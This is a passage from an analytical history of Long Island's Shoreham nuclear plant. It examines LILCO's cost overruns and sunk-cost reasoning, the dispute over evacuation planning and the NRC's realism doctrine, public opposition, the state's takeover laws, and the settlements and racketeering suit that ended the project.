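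If the manager in the model made a mistake, it was therefore in the forecast rather than the decision. Radzicki and colleagues are too kind in saying that their manager could be faulted only for not knowing the future with certainty. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, a manager who gave the bad news more weight early on could have stopped. By the time LILCO's estimate reached $1.5 billion, it had jumped three times since 1967, each time by a larger proportion than before, so the company's managers had good reason to distrust it.

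A project's failure to finish on a given budget is also evidence about how much more it will need, as McAfee and colleagues (2007) point out in a passage that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes. More spending usually means that success is closer, but it may also mean that the project is harder than anyone thought. Shoreham's history supported both conclusions, since the plant grew more complete each year while the estimate for the rest became more doubtful.

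### Being nearly finished

The owner of a nearly finished project usually has little more to spend on it, which is a good reason to continue. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, noticed that earlier experiments had not separated nearness to completion from money already spent. In one well-known experiment, participants told that they had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget were also told that their project was 90 per cent complete, so it was unclear whether they continued because of the money spent or the progress made.

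Conlon and Garland separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of how close a project was to completion. They asked 582 business students to play the president of a company developing a material for submarines. Some were told they had spent $1 million, others $5 million or $9 million, and that the project was 10, 50 or 90 per cent complete. The average stated likelihood of approving the next $1 million rose from 60 per cent when the project was 10 per cent complete to 72 per cent when it was 90 per cent complete. The amount already spent made no significant difference.

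A second experiment, with 226 students, kept the unspent budget the same for all the students who were told about it. The likelihood rose from 40 to 58 per cent with greater completion, and past spending again had no significant effect. As Conlon and Garland admit, the students had nothing at stake, so the experiments may have missed the pressure to justify a personal decision. In their later paper, Garland and Conlon wrote that most real case studies have the same problem separating money spent from work completed.

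Conlon and Garland thought it no more rational to be swayed by how nearly complete a project is than by sunk costs, but their experiments do not rule out a sensible explanation. The next $1 million is likely to do much more to finish a project that is 90 per cent complete than one that is 10 per cent complete, and the students may have been responding to that. LILCO could make the same argument in 1984, but Shoreham also needed a licence and an emergency plan, whereas the students' project needed only more work.

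### Who was to blame for the overrun

In the 1982 brochure that Davis summarises, LILCO explained how changes in federal rules had raised the plant's cost. It described tearing out installed equipment, often disturbing other equipment, and fitting new components into an already crowded containment building. Because the rules kept changing, contractors would not bid at a fixed price until near the end, so LILCO had to pay whatever the work cost plus a fee. The company also blamed inflation, high interest rates and opponents who, it said, had turned the licensing hearings from 1970 onwards into a spectacle for the press.

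Other plants had many of the same problems. Time reported that American reactors were taking a dozen years from the start of construction to begin operating, partly because of changing NRC requirements and the lack of a standard design. According to the Energy Information Administration, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months after Three Mile Island and began to require approved evacuation plans. Even Shoreham's diesel failure in 1983 was partly bad luck, because engines from the same manufacturer had vibration problems at plants across the country. These industry-wide problems help excuse Shoreham's high cost, but they are a weaker excuse for continuing to spend money on it, since utilities that faced the same rules cancelled dozens of plants.

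A critic could blame one item in LILCO's list on poor planning by its managers. When parts arrived late, they often installed whatever was available, out of the planned order. LILCO called this the best of several bad choices.

The most important official judgement on the matter was the PSC's decision in December 1985 to disallow $1.4 billion. The New York State Comptroller reports the amount but doesn't list management's mistakes or give the calculation behind it. Such a disallowance implies a comparison with what a well-managed project would have cost. If the PSC excluded $1.4 billion of a final $5.6 billion, it in effect accepted that a prudent LILCO would still have spent about $4.2 billion, seven and a half times the 1973 estimate. On that reckoning, management's errors account for a little over a quarter of the overrun since 1973.

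This gives LILCO some support. The ruling also did not find that the company should have abandoned the plant years earlier. When LILCO estimated the whole project at $1.5 billion, it cannot have spent more than that, so over $4 billion of the final cost came later. A finding that it should have stopped then would have excluded far more than $1.4 billion. The New York State Legislature judged LILCO more harshly in the LIPA law seven months later.

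But a regulator has to consider more than blame. The borrowing had brought LILCO, which supplied Long Island's electricity, close to bankruptcy, and a much larger disallowance might have put it out of business. The $4.2 billion is therefore weak evidence that the PSC thought the rest of the money was well spent.

LILCO's officials said the company had suffered for its mistakes. They told the Comptroller that the affair had caused a major "shake-up" in management and that shareholders had gone five years without dividends, a loss the officials valued at about $1 billion. Shareholders lost less from the disallowance than it appears, because LILCO could deduct over $780 million of the disallowed cost from its taxable income. The company replied that it would have received a similar tax allowance for depreciation if the plant had operated.

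### When the defence holds

The economic defence of the plant is strong for the 1960s, when LILCO expected the country's two decades of growth to continue and chose the technology that appeared cheapest. It is still fairly good for 1973. The cost estimate had more than doubled since 1969, but the company had built almost nothing, and that year's oil crisis soon gave it a new reason to want a plant that burned no oil.

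The case for finishing the plant is weakest for the late 1970s, when the estimate was at or near $1.5 billion. Demand had slowed, other utilities were cancelling plants, and most of the final cost was still to come. LILCO went on to spend at least another $2.1 billion, even leaving out all $2 billion of Shoreham's interest. If the finished plant was worth $3 billion, spending that much made sense only with at least a 70 per cent chance of a licence. LILCO did not know the plant would cost so much, but its record of failed estimates should have made it suspect a large overrun, and stopping then would have saved far more than stopping later.

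By 1983 the calculation again favoured finishing the plant, partly because LILCO had waited so long. The plant was nearly built, so a moderate chance of a licence was enough to justify completing it, and the NRC did eventually grant one. By 1985 the weak point was the assumption that a licence would allow the plant to run. Operation also depended on New York State, so the calculation should use the chance of operating. If a full licence was 80 per cent likely, but the state was only 20 per cent likely to let LILCO use it, the chance of operating was 16 per cent.

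After the LIPA law of July 1986, with oil cheap and the state committed to closing the plant, little remained of the case for running Shoreham. LILCO still had a financial reason to keep it, because keeping an idle reactor cost far less than building one and the state had to acquire the plant before it could close it.

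## Whether Long Island could be evacuated, and who had the right to decide

When LILCO began building Shoreham in 1973, it did not need a plan for evacuating nearby residents. State and local governments could choose whether to prepare for a nuclear accident, according to *Emergency Planning* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress. By 1983, Suffolk County's refusal to adopt an evacuation plan had become the main obstacle to the plant's licence.

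### How Three Mile Island gave the county a lever

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 exposed poor coordination between the utility and nearby local governments. Congress responded in 1980 with a law that allowed the NRC to license a new plant only if a state or local emergency plan met the commission's guidelines or, where no such plan existed, a "State, local, or utility plan" gave reasonable assurance that the plant would not endanger the public. Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. United States* (1989), a reprint of a later court ruling, quotes the law.

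A few weeks later the NRC issued its own rule, *Emergency Planning* (1980), which required utilities to submit the emergency plans of state and local governments along with their own. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help in disasters, would review the plans and watch rehearsals, but the NRC would make the final decision.

Congress had mentioned utility plans in the law, so it had allowed for the possibility that a local government would not produce an adequate plan. The NRC, however, assumed in its detailed standards that local governments would cooperate, and its rule did not discuss a plan that a utility had written alone. This gap became important at Shoreham because, until the NRC dealt with it, a county could hold up a licence by doing nothing.

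### The county's studies and its refusal

Suffolk County cooperated at first and took $150,000 from LILCO towards an emergency plan, but it returned the money in March 1982 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. It then hired its own experts for about $600,000, according to its motion to the NRC (Suffolk County, 1983). The experts estimated how much radiation an accident might release, how it would affect residents' health and how long the roads would take to clear. They surveyed residents about what they would do in an accident, and asked school bus drivers and volunteer firefighters whether they would report for duty promptly or go to their own families first.

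In May 1982, without waiting for the results, LILCO revised earlier work by county planners, titled it "Suffolk County Radiological Emergency Response Plan" and sent it to the state's Disaster Preparedness Commission. County legislators called this "unwarranted and arrogant". The commission rejected the document as deficient.

The county's experts delivered a draft plan in December 1982. The legislature held eight days of hearings, at which Matthew Cordaro and seven experts spoke for LILCO. Some members also travelled to Three Mile Island to question local officials. On 17 February 1983 the legislature voted 15 to 1 to reject both the county experts' draft and LILCO's document, and to adopt no plan.

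The legislators' main reason was that Long Island is long and narrow, so people east of the plant would have to drive past it to get away, possibly through the radioactive plume. They estimated that an evacuation could take 14 to 30 hours, because there were few suitable roads, police would take time to mobilize, and many people would leave without an order and block traffic. They concluded that if an evacuation took more than 10 hours, people would be stuck on the road and exposed to high levels of radiation. Sheltering indoors would not protect enough people either.

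In its resolution, the county also held that adopting any plan would mislead residents into believing they were safe. A poor plan is better than none if the plant is going to run anyway. But Shoreham needed a plan in order to run, so by writing a poor one the county would have helped to create the danger.

Mario Cuomo, the newly elected governor, ordered state officials not to approve any plan that LILCO sponsored. According to GAO, the state agreed not to impose a plan on the county because it could not protect the public adequately by itself.

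Six days after the vote, Suffolk County asked the NRC to end the licensing case because no local emergency plan existed or ever would. An NRC rule let a good feature of one plan make up for a weakness in another. The county argued that the rule was meant for isolated problems, such as poor radio communication, and not for the absence of a whole plan. The NRC's licensing board refused the request, and the commission upheld the refusal in May 1983. LILCO could therefore seek a licence with its own plan.

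### The case for licensing the plant

Much of the disagreement was over how many people would have to move. Federal rules required evacuation planning for a zone of about 10 miles around a reactor, so LILCO had to show only that it could get people out of that zone, not off the island. Part of the zone was the open water of Long Island Sound. The county's estimate of 14 to 30 hours, by contrast, assumed that large numbers of people would leave without being ordered to.

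How people would behave in an accident determined which estimate was more useful. The county had some reason for its view, because far more people fled Three Mile Island than officials had advised to leave. But survey answers about an imagined accident are weak evidence of what residents or bus drivers would do in a real one.

LILCO's plan relied on its own employees and contractors, organized as the Local Emergency Response Organization, to sound 89 sirens, direct traffic, arrange buses and check evacuees for contamination. LILCO was the first applicant for a reactor licence to take on this work because of opposition from state and local governments, according to the NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), a ruling by one of the commission's licensing boards.

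Answering questions about its rules, the NRC wrote that many sites presented some kind of evacuation difficulty, and that in every case it had found reasonable assurance of adequate protection. This weakens the county's claim that no plan could work on Long Island. But the NRC explained in the same answer that state and local governments had helped solve the problems at those other sites.

Supporters of the plant also objected to letting a locality in effect veto a federal licence. Congress had made one national body responsible for deciding whether reactors were safe. If a county could override that body by declining to plan for an evacuation, any county could block any reactor, even one it had earlier welcomed. Suffolk's county executive had told a federal licensing board in September 1970 that it should let LILCO build Shoreham immediately. LILCO had spent billions of dollars since then,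 and the island's geography was the same as it had been in 1970.

The county could fairly reply that people had learned things about evacuation from Three Mile Island that nobody knew in 1970, and that it deserved a say because its own police and firefighters would have to do the dangerous work. Neither side's argument settles the matter on principle. In practice, it depended on which decisions federal law left to local governments.

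### What the courts let the county do

Under the rule of pre-emption, federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter. Two months after the county's vote, the US Supreme Court explained how this rule applies to nuclear power, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), or *PG&E*. California had banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The court upheld the ban because it accepted California's explanation that the purpose was economic, since reactors might become unreliable and expensive if the waste problem wasn't solved. It held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but that states kept their traditional power to decide whether they needed a new plant, what kind to build, where to put it and what customers would pay.

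A state could therefore obstruct a reactor for economic reasons but not for safety reasons, even if both had the same effect. *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, a law-journal article critical of New York, treats this distinction as something of a fiction, arguing that *PG&E* let states act on worries about radiation as long as they claimed another reason.

Suffolk County had made no such claim. Its resolution was entirely about radiation, so a county ban on running Shoreham would almost certainly have failed in court. But the county had only withheld its own help, which federal judges treated differently from a ban. In March 1985, a district court ruled in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* that a county could decline to take part in evacuation planning. The federal appeals court agreed in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987), noting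 that the county's resolutions did not prevent LILCO from applying to the NRC for a licence.

The county lost in court when it went beyond refusal. It sued LILCO on behalf of ratepayers, claiming that defective construction had made the plant unsafe and electricity too expensive. In *Suffolk, County of v. Long Island Lighting Co* (1984), the appeals court held that federal and state law pre-empted these claims. In *Resolution No. 1255-1985* (1985), the county legislature then asserted a duty to stop others from usurping its police powers. A county law also made it a crime to play the part of local officials in a rehearsal of LILCO's plan. A federal judge struck that law down on 10 February 1986, three days before the rehearsal (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

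State law gave the opponents a much stronger argument. Under LILCO's plan, company employees would direct traffic and sound public alarms, jobs normally done by the police and other public authorities. In February 1985 a New York court ruled that LILCO had no legal authority to do them. The ruling affected the substance of the plan, because an NRC board found that an evacuation would take longer without traffic control.

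LILCO had expected this problem and had asked the licensing board to rule in its favour even if state law prohibited the functions it proposed to perform (LILCO 1984). It argued that federal law overrode any state prohibition, that officials would join in during a real emergency and so make its actions lawful, and that it did not need these functions to meet the NRC's standards. The board was not persuaded, and in 1985 it concluded that LILCO lacked the authority to carry out its plan. It added that even if LILCO had the authority, nobody could tell whether the plan would work while the state and the county opposed it.

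At the end of 1985, the county had something close to a veto. Federal courts would not force it to plan for an emergency, state law prevented LILCO from doing so in its place, and the NRC's board would not approve a plan under those conditions.

### What happened in the exercises

Before licensing a plant, the NRC also required a full rehearsal, or "exercise", of the emergency plan. FEMA was reluctant to hold one at Shoreham. It had checked LILCO's plan against 109 criteria and at first found 34 inadequacies. By early 1986 LILCO had reduced these to five. But LILCO could not remedy its lack of legal authority, and it could not get snow cleared from the evacuation routes without the government's help.

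In October 1985, FEMA warned the NRC that it could not draw any conclusion about public safety from an emergency exercise without the state and county. The NRC asked for a full-scale exercise anyway. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, explained in a January 1986 memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, that NRC officials would "stand in" for the absent state and local officials.

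The exercise on 13 February 1986 lasted about 12 hours, and 38 federal evaluators watched it. FEMA's assessment, which the NRC sent to LILCO as *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986*, praised the emergency centre and the overall management of the response but listed five deficiencies. LILCO's staff were slow to deal with a simulated blockage on an evacuation route. At one base, bus drivers did not receive their orders until two hours after the simulated emergency became serious. One driver then took 2 hours 10 minutes to reach his pick-up area, and another went to the wrong place. Traffic guides at a different base set off late. The news centre had too few copying machines to keep reporters up to date.

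FEMA defined a deficiency as a fault that would normally lead it to find emergency preparations inadequate. It made no finding, as it had said in advance. Its regional director wanted the report to state that, without the state and county, FEMA could not give reasonable assurance of public safety. FEMA's national director considered this a personal opinion and had the sentence deleted. GAO reported that the regional director resigned over it.

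The New York State Comptroller wrote in 1996 that federal officials had tested LILCO's plan in 1986 and "approved it without local participation". FEMA and NRC records contradict this. FEMA did not approve the plan, and its witnesses later told the licensing board that any finding would have been negative. In February 1988 the NRC board ruled that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws" in the plan, and that LILCO could not have a full-power licence until it corrected them. The Comptroller may have relied on LILCO, whose chairman had said the company received high marks in the preliminary assessments, or may have confused the 1986 exercise with a later one.

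LILCO had argued before the board that a flaw was fundamental only if the plan itself was badly conceived in a way that more training or equipment could not easily fix. Late buses would not count under this definition. The board rejected it because people would be just as unprotected whether the fault was hard or easy to fix, though it accepted that the failure had to be widespread, not a single mistake. Most of the flaws the board found were in communication. LILCO's organization had given confusing and conflicting information to the public and wrong information to reporters.

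The ruling went against LILCO, but it did little to support the county's original claim. The board blamed how LILCO's staff performed, which practice could improve, not the width of Long Island's roads. No members of the public left their homes during the exercise, so it could not show whether an evacuation would take 14 hours, 30 hours or much less.

LILCO held another exercise over three days in June 1988 and did better than it had in 1986. This time FEMA found no deficiencies. Jack Sable, the agency's new regional director, reported in September that 94 elements of the plan were adequate and seven were not. One remaining fault was that emergency radio messages were too long and buried new information in the middle. He recommended a finding of reasonable assurance. But the NRC had asked FEMA to assume that state and local officials would do their best in an emergency, follow LILCO's plan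 and have the resources to carry out their part of it. Those assumptions settled some of the most disputed questions in advance.

### How the NRC removed the obstacle

The NRC had introduced the main assumption in a 1986 ruling on Shoreham. The commissioners reasoned that if LILCO ran the plant and had a serious accident, state and county officials would have a legal duty to help and would turn to LILCO's plan, because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This became known as the "realism doctrine".

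In late 1987 the NRC wrote the doctrine into its rules. When a utility could not meet the usual standards because governments would not take part in emergency planning, the NRC could now presume that officials would generally follow the utility's plan in an emergency. Opponents could rebut the presumption, for example by offering an adequate plan of their own that they would use.

New York's clearest way to defeat LILCO's plan was to produce a better one, but a better plan would have given the NRC what it needed to license the plant. Opponents on Long Island complained that the NRC had changed the rules to suit the company. In a letter to one of them, the NRC (1988) defended the change as a responsible way to deal with governments that declined to plan.

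Massachusetts, New York, and several towns and campaign groups challenged the rule in court. Massachusetts was concerned about Seabrook, a reactor just over its border in New Hampshire. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule in September 1988. It found it reasonable to predict that governments would follow the only available plan in a real emergency, whatever they thought of it beforehand. It also noted that Congress had told the NRC three times since 1980 to consider utility plans. The court held that the NRC could reasonably conclude it needed the new rule to carry out that policy because some governments had refused to plan.

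The realism doctrine is more persuasive about officials' motives than about what they could achieve. A governor who opposed a reactor would be unlikely to leave people in the path of radiation just to show that evacuation could not work, but police who have never practised a plan may carry it out badly. The doctrine also does not address the county's point about the roads, or its doubt that bus drivers and firefighters would turn up. The court considered only whether the rule was lawful on its face, and left opponents free to challenge how the NRC applied it to a particular plant.

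An NRC panel approved Shoreham's licence that September. In November 1988, after the panel's decision, President Ronald Reagan signed an executive order directing FEMA to help with emergency planning wherever state or local governments refused, and to take command in an accident if no competent local authority was available. The order strengthened the NRC's position.

On 20 April 1989 the commission granted the full-power licence. It was the first the NRC had issued on the basis of a utility's own emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times. An NRC official later assured a Long Island resident that the decision rested partly on thousands of hours of inspections and on evaluations by the NRC and FEMA. By then LILCO had agreed with the state never to run the plant.

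### The public behind the officials

Opposition to Shoreham began before the evacuation dispute. In 1969 LILCO proposed another reactor at Lloyd Harbor, a more populated area nearer Manhattan. Residents defeated that proposal and then opposed Shoreham. Their organization, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, obtained a six-month delay before the first licensing hearings in 1970, according to LILCO's account in Davis.

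Shoreham had few opponents for most of the 1970s, and the first demonstration at the site, in June 1976, was small. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, turned the local cause into a mass movement. About two months later, on 3 June 1979, some 15,000 people protested at Shoreham, and the police arrested around 600 who had climbed the fences. Other accounts put the crowd at 18,000 and the arrests at 571.

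Although protests at the plant could not affect its federal licence, voters could influence the county legislature. Nora Bredes, who ran the Shoreham Opponents Coalition in the 1980s, focused mainly on voters and their representatives. She brought together more than two dozen local groups, including the Farm Bureau, lobbied officials, wrote pamphlets and organized advertising and rallies. Defenders of nuclear power have pointed out that the movement also had commercial allies. The documentary *Pandora's Promise* (2013) highlights anti-nuclear advertisements paid for by the Oil Heat Institute of Long Island, whose members sold a competing fuel. The advertisements may have helped the movement, but they do not explain why so many residents were ready to believe them.

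Polls by the newspaper *Newsday* found that 43 per cent of Long Islanders opposed the plant in 1981 and 74 per cent in 1986. When the county legislature voted in 1983, it was responding to a public that had been divided only two years earlier. Through its studies and hearings, the legislature told residents that they could not escape an accident, which probably created some of the later opposition.

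Two other events around the time of the second poll may also have affected opinion. Hurricane Gloria struck in September 1985, and LILCO took nearly two weeks to restore everyone's power, which gave customers new reason to doubt that the company could run a reactor. The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986, nine days after FEMA issued its report on the late buses. The New York State Comptroller noted that the accident forced 49,000 people from their homes, and that many people believed it had increased Long Islanders' fear of nuclear power. Two polls five years apart cannot separate these influences from each other, or from anger about the plant's cost.

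### Whether lost trust was decisive

Joan Aron's *Licensed to Kill?* (1998), the first detailed book on the NRC's part in the dispute, argues that Shoreham closed because the public stopped trusting the commission and the nuclear industry. Aron also blames LILCO's managers for losing their customers' goodwill by refusing to take the public's concerns seriously, and for a lack of foresight in pressing on as the economics of nuclear power and the demand for electricity turned against them.

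The evacuation dispute gives her argument considerable support. Suffolk's geography did not change between 1970, when the county executive wanted the plant immediately, and 1983, when the legislature called evacuation impossible. Three Mile Island had taught officials something about evacuation by then, but it had also given them reason to doubt experts who told them not to worry. In 1982, LILCO offended the officials whose cooperation it most needed by submitting a plan under the county's name. When the NRC changed its rule, opponents took this as proof that the commission would find a way to license the plant whatever the evidence. Both moves had reasonable legal or commercial purposes, but they made later assurances harder to believe.

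Aron's account also explains the politics better than the industry's usual one. Davis, who writes for the American Nuclear Society, blames "uneducated fear and party line politics". Fear certainly played a part, but the legislature had members of both parties and voted 15 to 1, so the vote could not have followed party lines. The legislature had also paid for detailed studies before it voted, so it is unfair to call the opponents uneducated, even if the studies can be disputed.

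Lost trust alone is a less convincing explanation. By 1986 three-quarters of Long Islanders opposed the plant, but the NRC still licensed it. Distrust could affect the outcome only through people who had power over LILCO, such as the county's legislators, the governor and the PSC. It also grew in many parts of the country after Three Mile Island, including around Seabrook, which eventually opened. Lost trust helps explain why Long Island officials found it safe, and even popular, to refuse LILCO's requests, but not why LILCO gave in after beating them before the NRC.

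### What the refusal achieved

The county and the state delayed Shoreham's full-power licence by several years. They did not cause all of the six years between the county's vote and the licence, because the backup diesels failed in 1983 and LILCO could not begin low-power tests until July 1985. The full-power licence came 45 months later, in April 1989. LILCO caused part of that wait, because its staff performed badly in a 1986 exercise and it had to hold another.

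At LILCO's carrying cost of about $30 million a month, 45 months comes to $1.35 billion. A figure GAO got from a Shoreham official in 1986 supports an estimate of this size. The official said LILCO had spent about $4.6 billion by July of that year. The final cost was $5.6 billion, so if the official was right, LILCO added roughly $1 billion to the cost of a finished reactor while it waited for permission to use it. Carrying costs of $30 million a month for 33 months would account for almost all of that increase.

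The county's refusal blocked the licence only as long as the NRC's rules depended on local governments' cooperation, and the NRC could rewrite those rules. After it did so and LILCO's staff passed an emergency exercise, the county could no longer use emergency planning to stop the licence.

But the timing mattered, because New York had no law in 1983 that allowed it to take over LILCO and close Shoreham, but it had one by July 1986. If the NRC had adopted its realism doctrine in 1983, LILCO might have corrected its plan and obtained a full-power licence before that law existed. The state would then have had to close a plant that was already supplying customers.

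## How money and the threat of takeover produced the 1989 settlement

While the NRC moved towards licensing Shoreham, LILCO was running out of money. The idle plant cost about $30 million a month, and only the PSC could let the company charge customers more. The governor appoints the PSC's members with the state senate's consent, so New York's politicians could put pressure on LILCO that had nothing to do with evacuation or reactor safety.

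### A company that depended on its regulator

From 1974, long before Shoreham was ready, LILCO sought and received many rate increases based partly on the cost of building it, according to the federal appeal ruling in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Company* (Second Circuit, 1990). The PSC supported the project at that time. In *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Cuomo* (1987), the federal judge Munson quoted the PSC's order of April 1975, in which the commissioners saw "no basis" for deferring construction and warned that deliberate delay would not be prudent. They added that, with so much money spent or committed, the project had "acquired a momentum of its own".

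The PSC later granted further rate increases to keep LILCO out of bankruptcy. In the LIPA Act, the legislature called this help "extraordinary and unprecedented" and noted that the help would stop if LILCO filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can give a company time to renegotiate its debts, but it would also have immediately cut LILCO's income.

The company also saved cash by suspending dividends for five years. Based on its officials' estimate of the dividends' value, this saved around $200 million a year, a little over half of Shoreham's annual carrying cost. But people buy utility shares mainly for the dividends, so LILCO could not easily raise money by selling new shares. It had to rely on lenders, who charge higher interest when a company's debt is rated below "investment grade", the level at which rating agencies consider a borrower reasonably safe.

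LILCO's leadership also changed in 1984, when Charles Pierce, the chairman, and Wilfred Uhl, the president since 1978, gave up their posts and William Catacosinos became chairman. Escalation research suggests that new leaders find it easier to abandon a project than the people who chose it do. Catacosinos did not abandon Shoreham at first. LILCO began testing the reactor in 1985 and kept seeking a licence until 1989. He probably had less reason than Pierce or Uhl to regard closing the plant as a personal defeat, which may have helped the later negotiations. But the final agreement came five years after he became chairman, so outside pressure explains its timing better.

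In September 1987 the PSC refused LILCO a rate increase. The Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* reported that an industry spokesman thought this had settled the plant's fate. He took the refusal as a message that LILCO would not get more money even with a licence. He was a lobbyist explaining his industry's defeat, so his remark is weak evidence of the commissioners' motives and better evidence of how the refusal looked to the plant's supporters. Without higher rates, even a working reactor might not have earned enough to pay LILCO's debts.

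### The two laws of July 1986

Under the LIPA Act, the new authority could take over LILCO by negotiating with its board, making a tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from their owners at a stated price) or using condemnation (compulsory purchase).

Compensation was a serious difficulty. One way to value a power station is to estimate the cost of rebuilding it and deduct wear, which could have made the state pay billions of dollars for Shoreham, a reactor it intended to scrap. The legislature argued that this method might give LILCO "an unwarranted windfall", since nobody would rebuild the company's assets after the state took them, and wrote its own valuation rules into the Act. It also blamed LILCO's poor profits on mismanagement and denied that any government body had caused them.

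LILCO sued over the LIPA Act, claiming that its shareholders would not receive fair compensation. Judge Munson upheld the act, but LILCO appealed, so neither side knew what the state would have to pay.

Another obstacle was the Act's condition that a takeover must not leave customers paying higher rates. During the debates, Senator James Lack said the governor had asked for the conditions that might prevent a takeover. Another supporter, Senator Olga Mendez, thought a takeover might take five to ten years or never happen, according to the New York Appellate Division (1990), the state court that heard the first appeals against the settlement.

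LIPA and LILCO disagreed about whether a takeover would meet the condition on rates. In June 1986 the Sawhill Panel Report estimated that public ownership could, under certain conditions, cut electricity costs by 7 to 9 per cent and save customers about $3 billion over 15 years. In its own 1987 study, LILCO predicted that rates would be about 6 per cent higher under public ownership. LIPA then hired a research firm, which predicted savings in March 1988.

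A companion law, the Used and Useful Act, barred LILCO from recovering the cost of building Shoreham through its rates if the plant was not in commercial operation by 3 January 1989. The law took its name from the idea that customers should pay only for equipment that is working for them. LILCO had already lost $1.4 billion through the prudence disallowance, and this law put the other $4.2 billion at risk. The state was also helping to delay the licence, so it could help make LILCO miss the deadline and lose that money.

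According to Judge Meskill of the federal appeals court, Munson gave LILCO a judgment against the law, and Governor Cuomo and the PSC appealed. When the parties reached their final agreement in February 1989, the deadline had passed and the appeal was still undecided, so LILCO could not be sure the judgment would stand.

### Three offers for the company

LIPA offered to buy all of LILCO's shares for $8.75 each in March 1988, $10 in April and $12 in May. LILCO's board rejected all three offers. The New York State Comptroller does not give the directors' reasons, but the circumstances suggest several.

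By refusing twice, the board had got the offer raised by 37 per cent in about two months. The directors also had reason to think LIPA could afford more. LILCO argued that the share price, within reason, made little difference to the total cost of a takeover. The shares were the smaller part of that cost, since PSC analysts expected LIPA to issue at least $8 billion in bonds.

Waiting could also make LILCO more valuable. The NRC had changed its emergency-planning rule in October 1987, so LILCO had a good chance of a licence. The New York Appellate Division later observed that acquiring Shoreham and LILCO would probably cost substantially more once the plant was running.

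LIPA's other options were a hostile takeover or condemnation, which its officials told the Comptroller would be very expensive and time-consuming. LIPA would first have to persuade LILCO's shareholders to overrule the board or go to court over the value of LILCO's assets. LILCO could also use its own study to argue that the takeover failed the test on rates.

LILCO's board probably served its shareholders reasonably well by refusing $12 a share in May 1988. LIPA returned in October 1994 with an offer of $21.50. A shareholder who had accepted the $12 and earned 9 per cent a year on it would have had almost as much by then, about $21, but those who kept their shares also collected dividends after LILCO resumed them.

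The bids failed, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the March offer gave new momentum to the talks between LILCO and the state. The offer made public ownership a real possibility for managers who wanted to keep the company independent.

### The agreement of May 1988

In May 1988 LILCO agreed in principle to sell Shoreham to the state for $1. Cuomo told reporters, "We have gotten everything we wanted." Under the agreement, LILCO would remain a private utility and receive rate increases of 5 per cent a year for three years, possibly followed by as many as seven more. It would also pay to decommission the plant, for which the Los Angeles Times reported an estimate of more than $400 million. The state's existing power authority would build new non-nuclear plants for Long Island.

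LILCO continued to seek a full-power licence. A standstill clause in the agreement required the company to keep the reactor at its existing test level if the NRC granted one.

The deal depended on rating agencies raising LILCO's debt to investment grade, so that the company could refinance $2 billion of it at a lower interest rate. A rate two percentage points lower, for example, would save $40 million a year. The governor's press secretary expected that these savings and a large tax write-off for closing the plant would eventually reduce customers' rates.

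The PSC's analysts preferred the settlement to a takeover. At hearings in July 1988, they argued that a takeover's risks would probably cancel out any savings for customers. The studies that predicted savings had assumed a fairly low share price, but a contested bid could push the price up. Condemnation might take years, and LIPA might also have to pay almost $1 billion in taxes that LILCO had deferred. Issuing so many tax-exempt bonds could raise borrowing costs for the state and its towns.

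The agreement nevertheless fell through. The Comptroller does not say why, but one likely reason is that parts of it needed the state legislature's approval. The 1989 agreement was conditional on approval by the PSC, LILCO's board and shareholders, and the trustees of the two state power authorities. The New York Appellate Division does not mention the legislature among those conditions, which suggests that the negotiators wanted to avoid a vote there.

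LILCO could hardly get an investment-grade rating while it faced a lawsuit that might bankrupt it. The suit went to trial in October 1988.

### The racketeering suit

On 3 March 1987 Suffolk County, five individual customers and a business sued LILCO under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress passed RICO mainly to fight organized crime, but it also lets private parties recover three times their losses from fraud. The plaintiffs claimed that LILCO had repeatedly lied to the PSC about the state of construction and when Shoreham would open, and that the commission had granted excessive rate increases as a result.

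The county's claims went to trial separately. After two months, on 5 December 1988, the jury decided that LILCO and Uhl had committed fraud in three of the eight PSC proceedings at issue. It awarded the county about $7.6 million, or $22.9 million once tripled. The case was civil, and the jury cleared Pierce and two vice-presidents in all eight proceedings, so News 12 is wrong to say that it found several executives guilty.

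LILCO could afford $22.9 million, but it might not have survived similar claims from all of its customers. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) put the possible cost of such a class action at $1.8 billion, and two months later *The Nation* (1989) put it at more than $4 billion. The plaintiffs had sought $8.7 billion. None of these figures reliably estimates what a court would have awarded, but even the lowest exceeded the PSC's disallowance.

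The trial judge, Weinstein (1989), concluded in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Co* that LILCO had made its estimates in good faith, and he attributed their errors to misplaced optimism, inexperience and events outside the company's control. He accepted that a reasonable jury could disagree with him about the evidence. But on 11 February 1989 he set the verdict aside on legal grounds, holding that Congress had not intended RICO to let a federal jury second-guess a state's electricity rates.

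Within days of the verdict against it being overturned, LILCO agreed to give its customers up to $400 million. An appeal court might have restored the verdict, and lenders would have to allow for that possibility until the claims were settled. The settlement was also less expensive than the $400 million total suggests, because most of the money was due years later. LILCO would pay up to $10 million for legal costs and $390 million in annual instalments from June 1990 to June 1999, most of it after 1995. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the instalments were worth about $215 million in mid-1989. If losing would have cost LILCO $4 billion, a roughly 6 per cent chance of losing was enough to justify the settlement.

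In approving the settlement, Weinstein relied on an expert who described a "boomerang effect". If LILCO paid more, investors might lose confidence in it and charge higher interest, which the PSC would let the company collect from customers. Above a certain amount, customers would in effect pay for their own compensation. The settlement barred LILCO from recovering the agreed payments through its rates.

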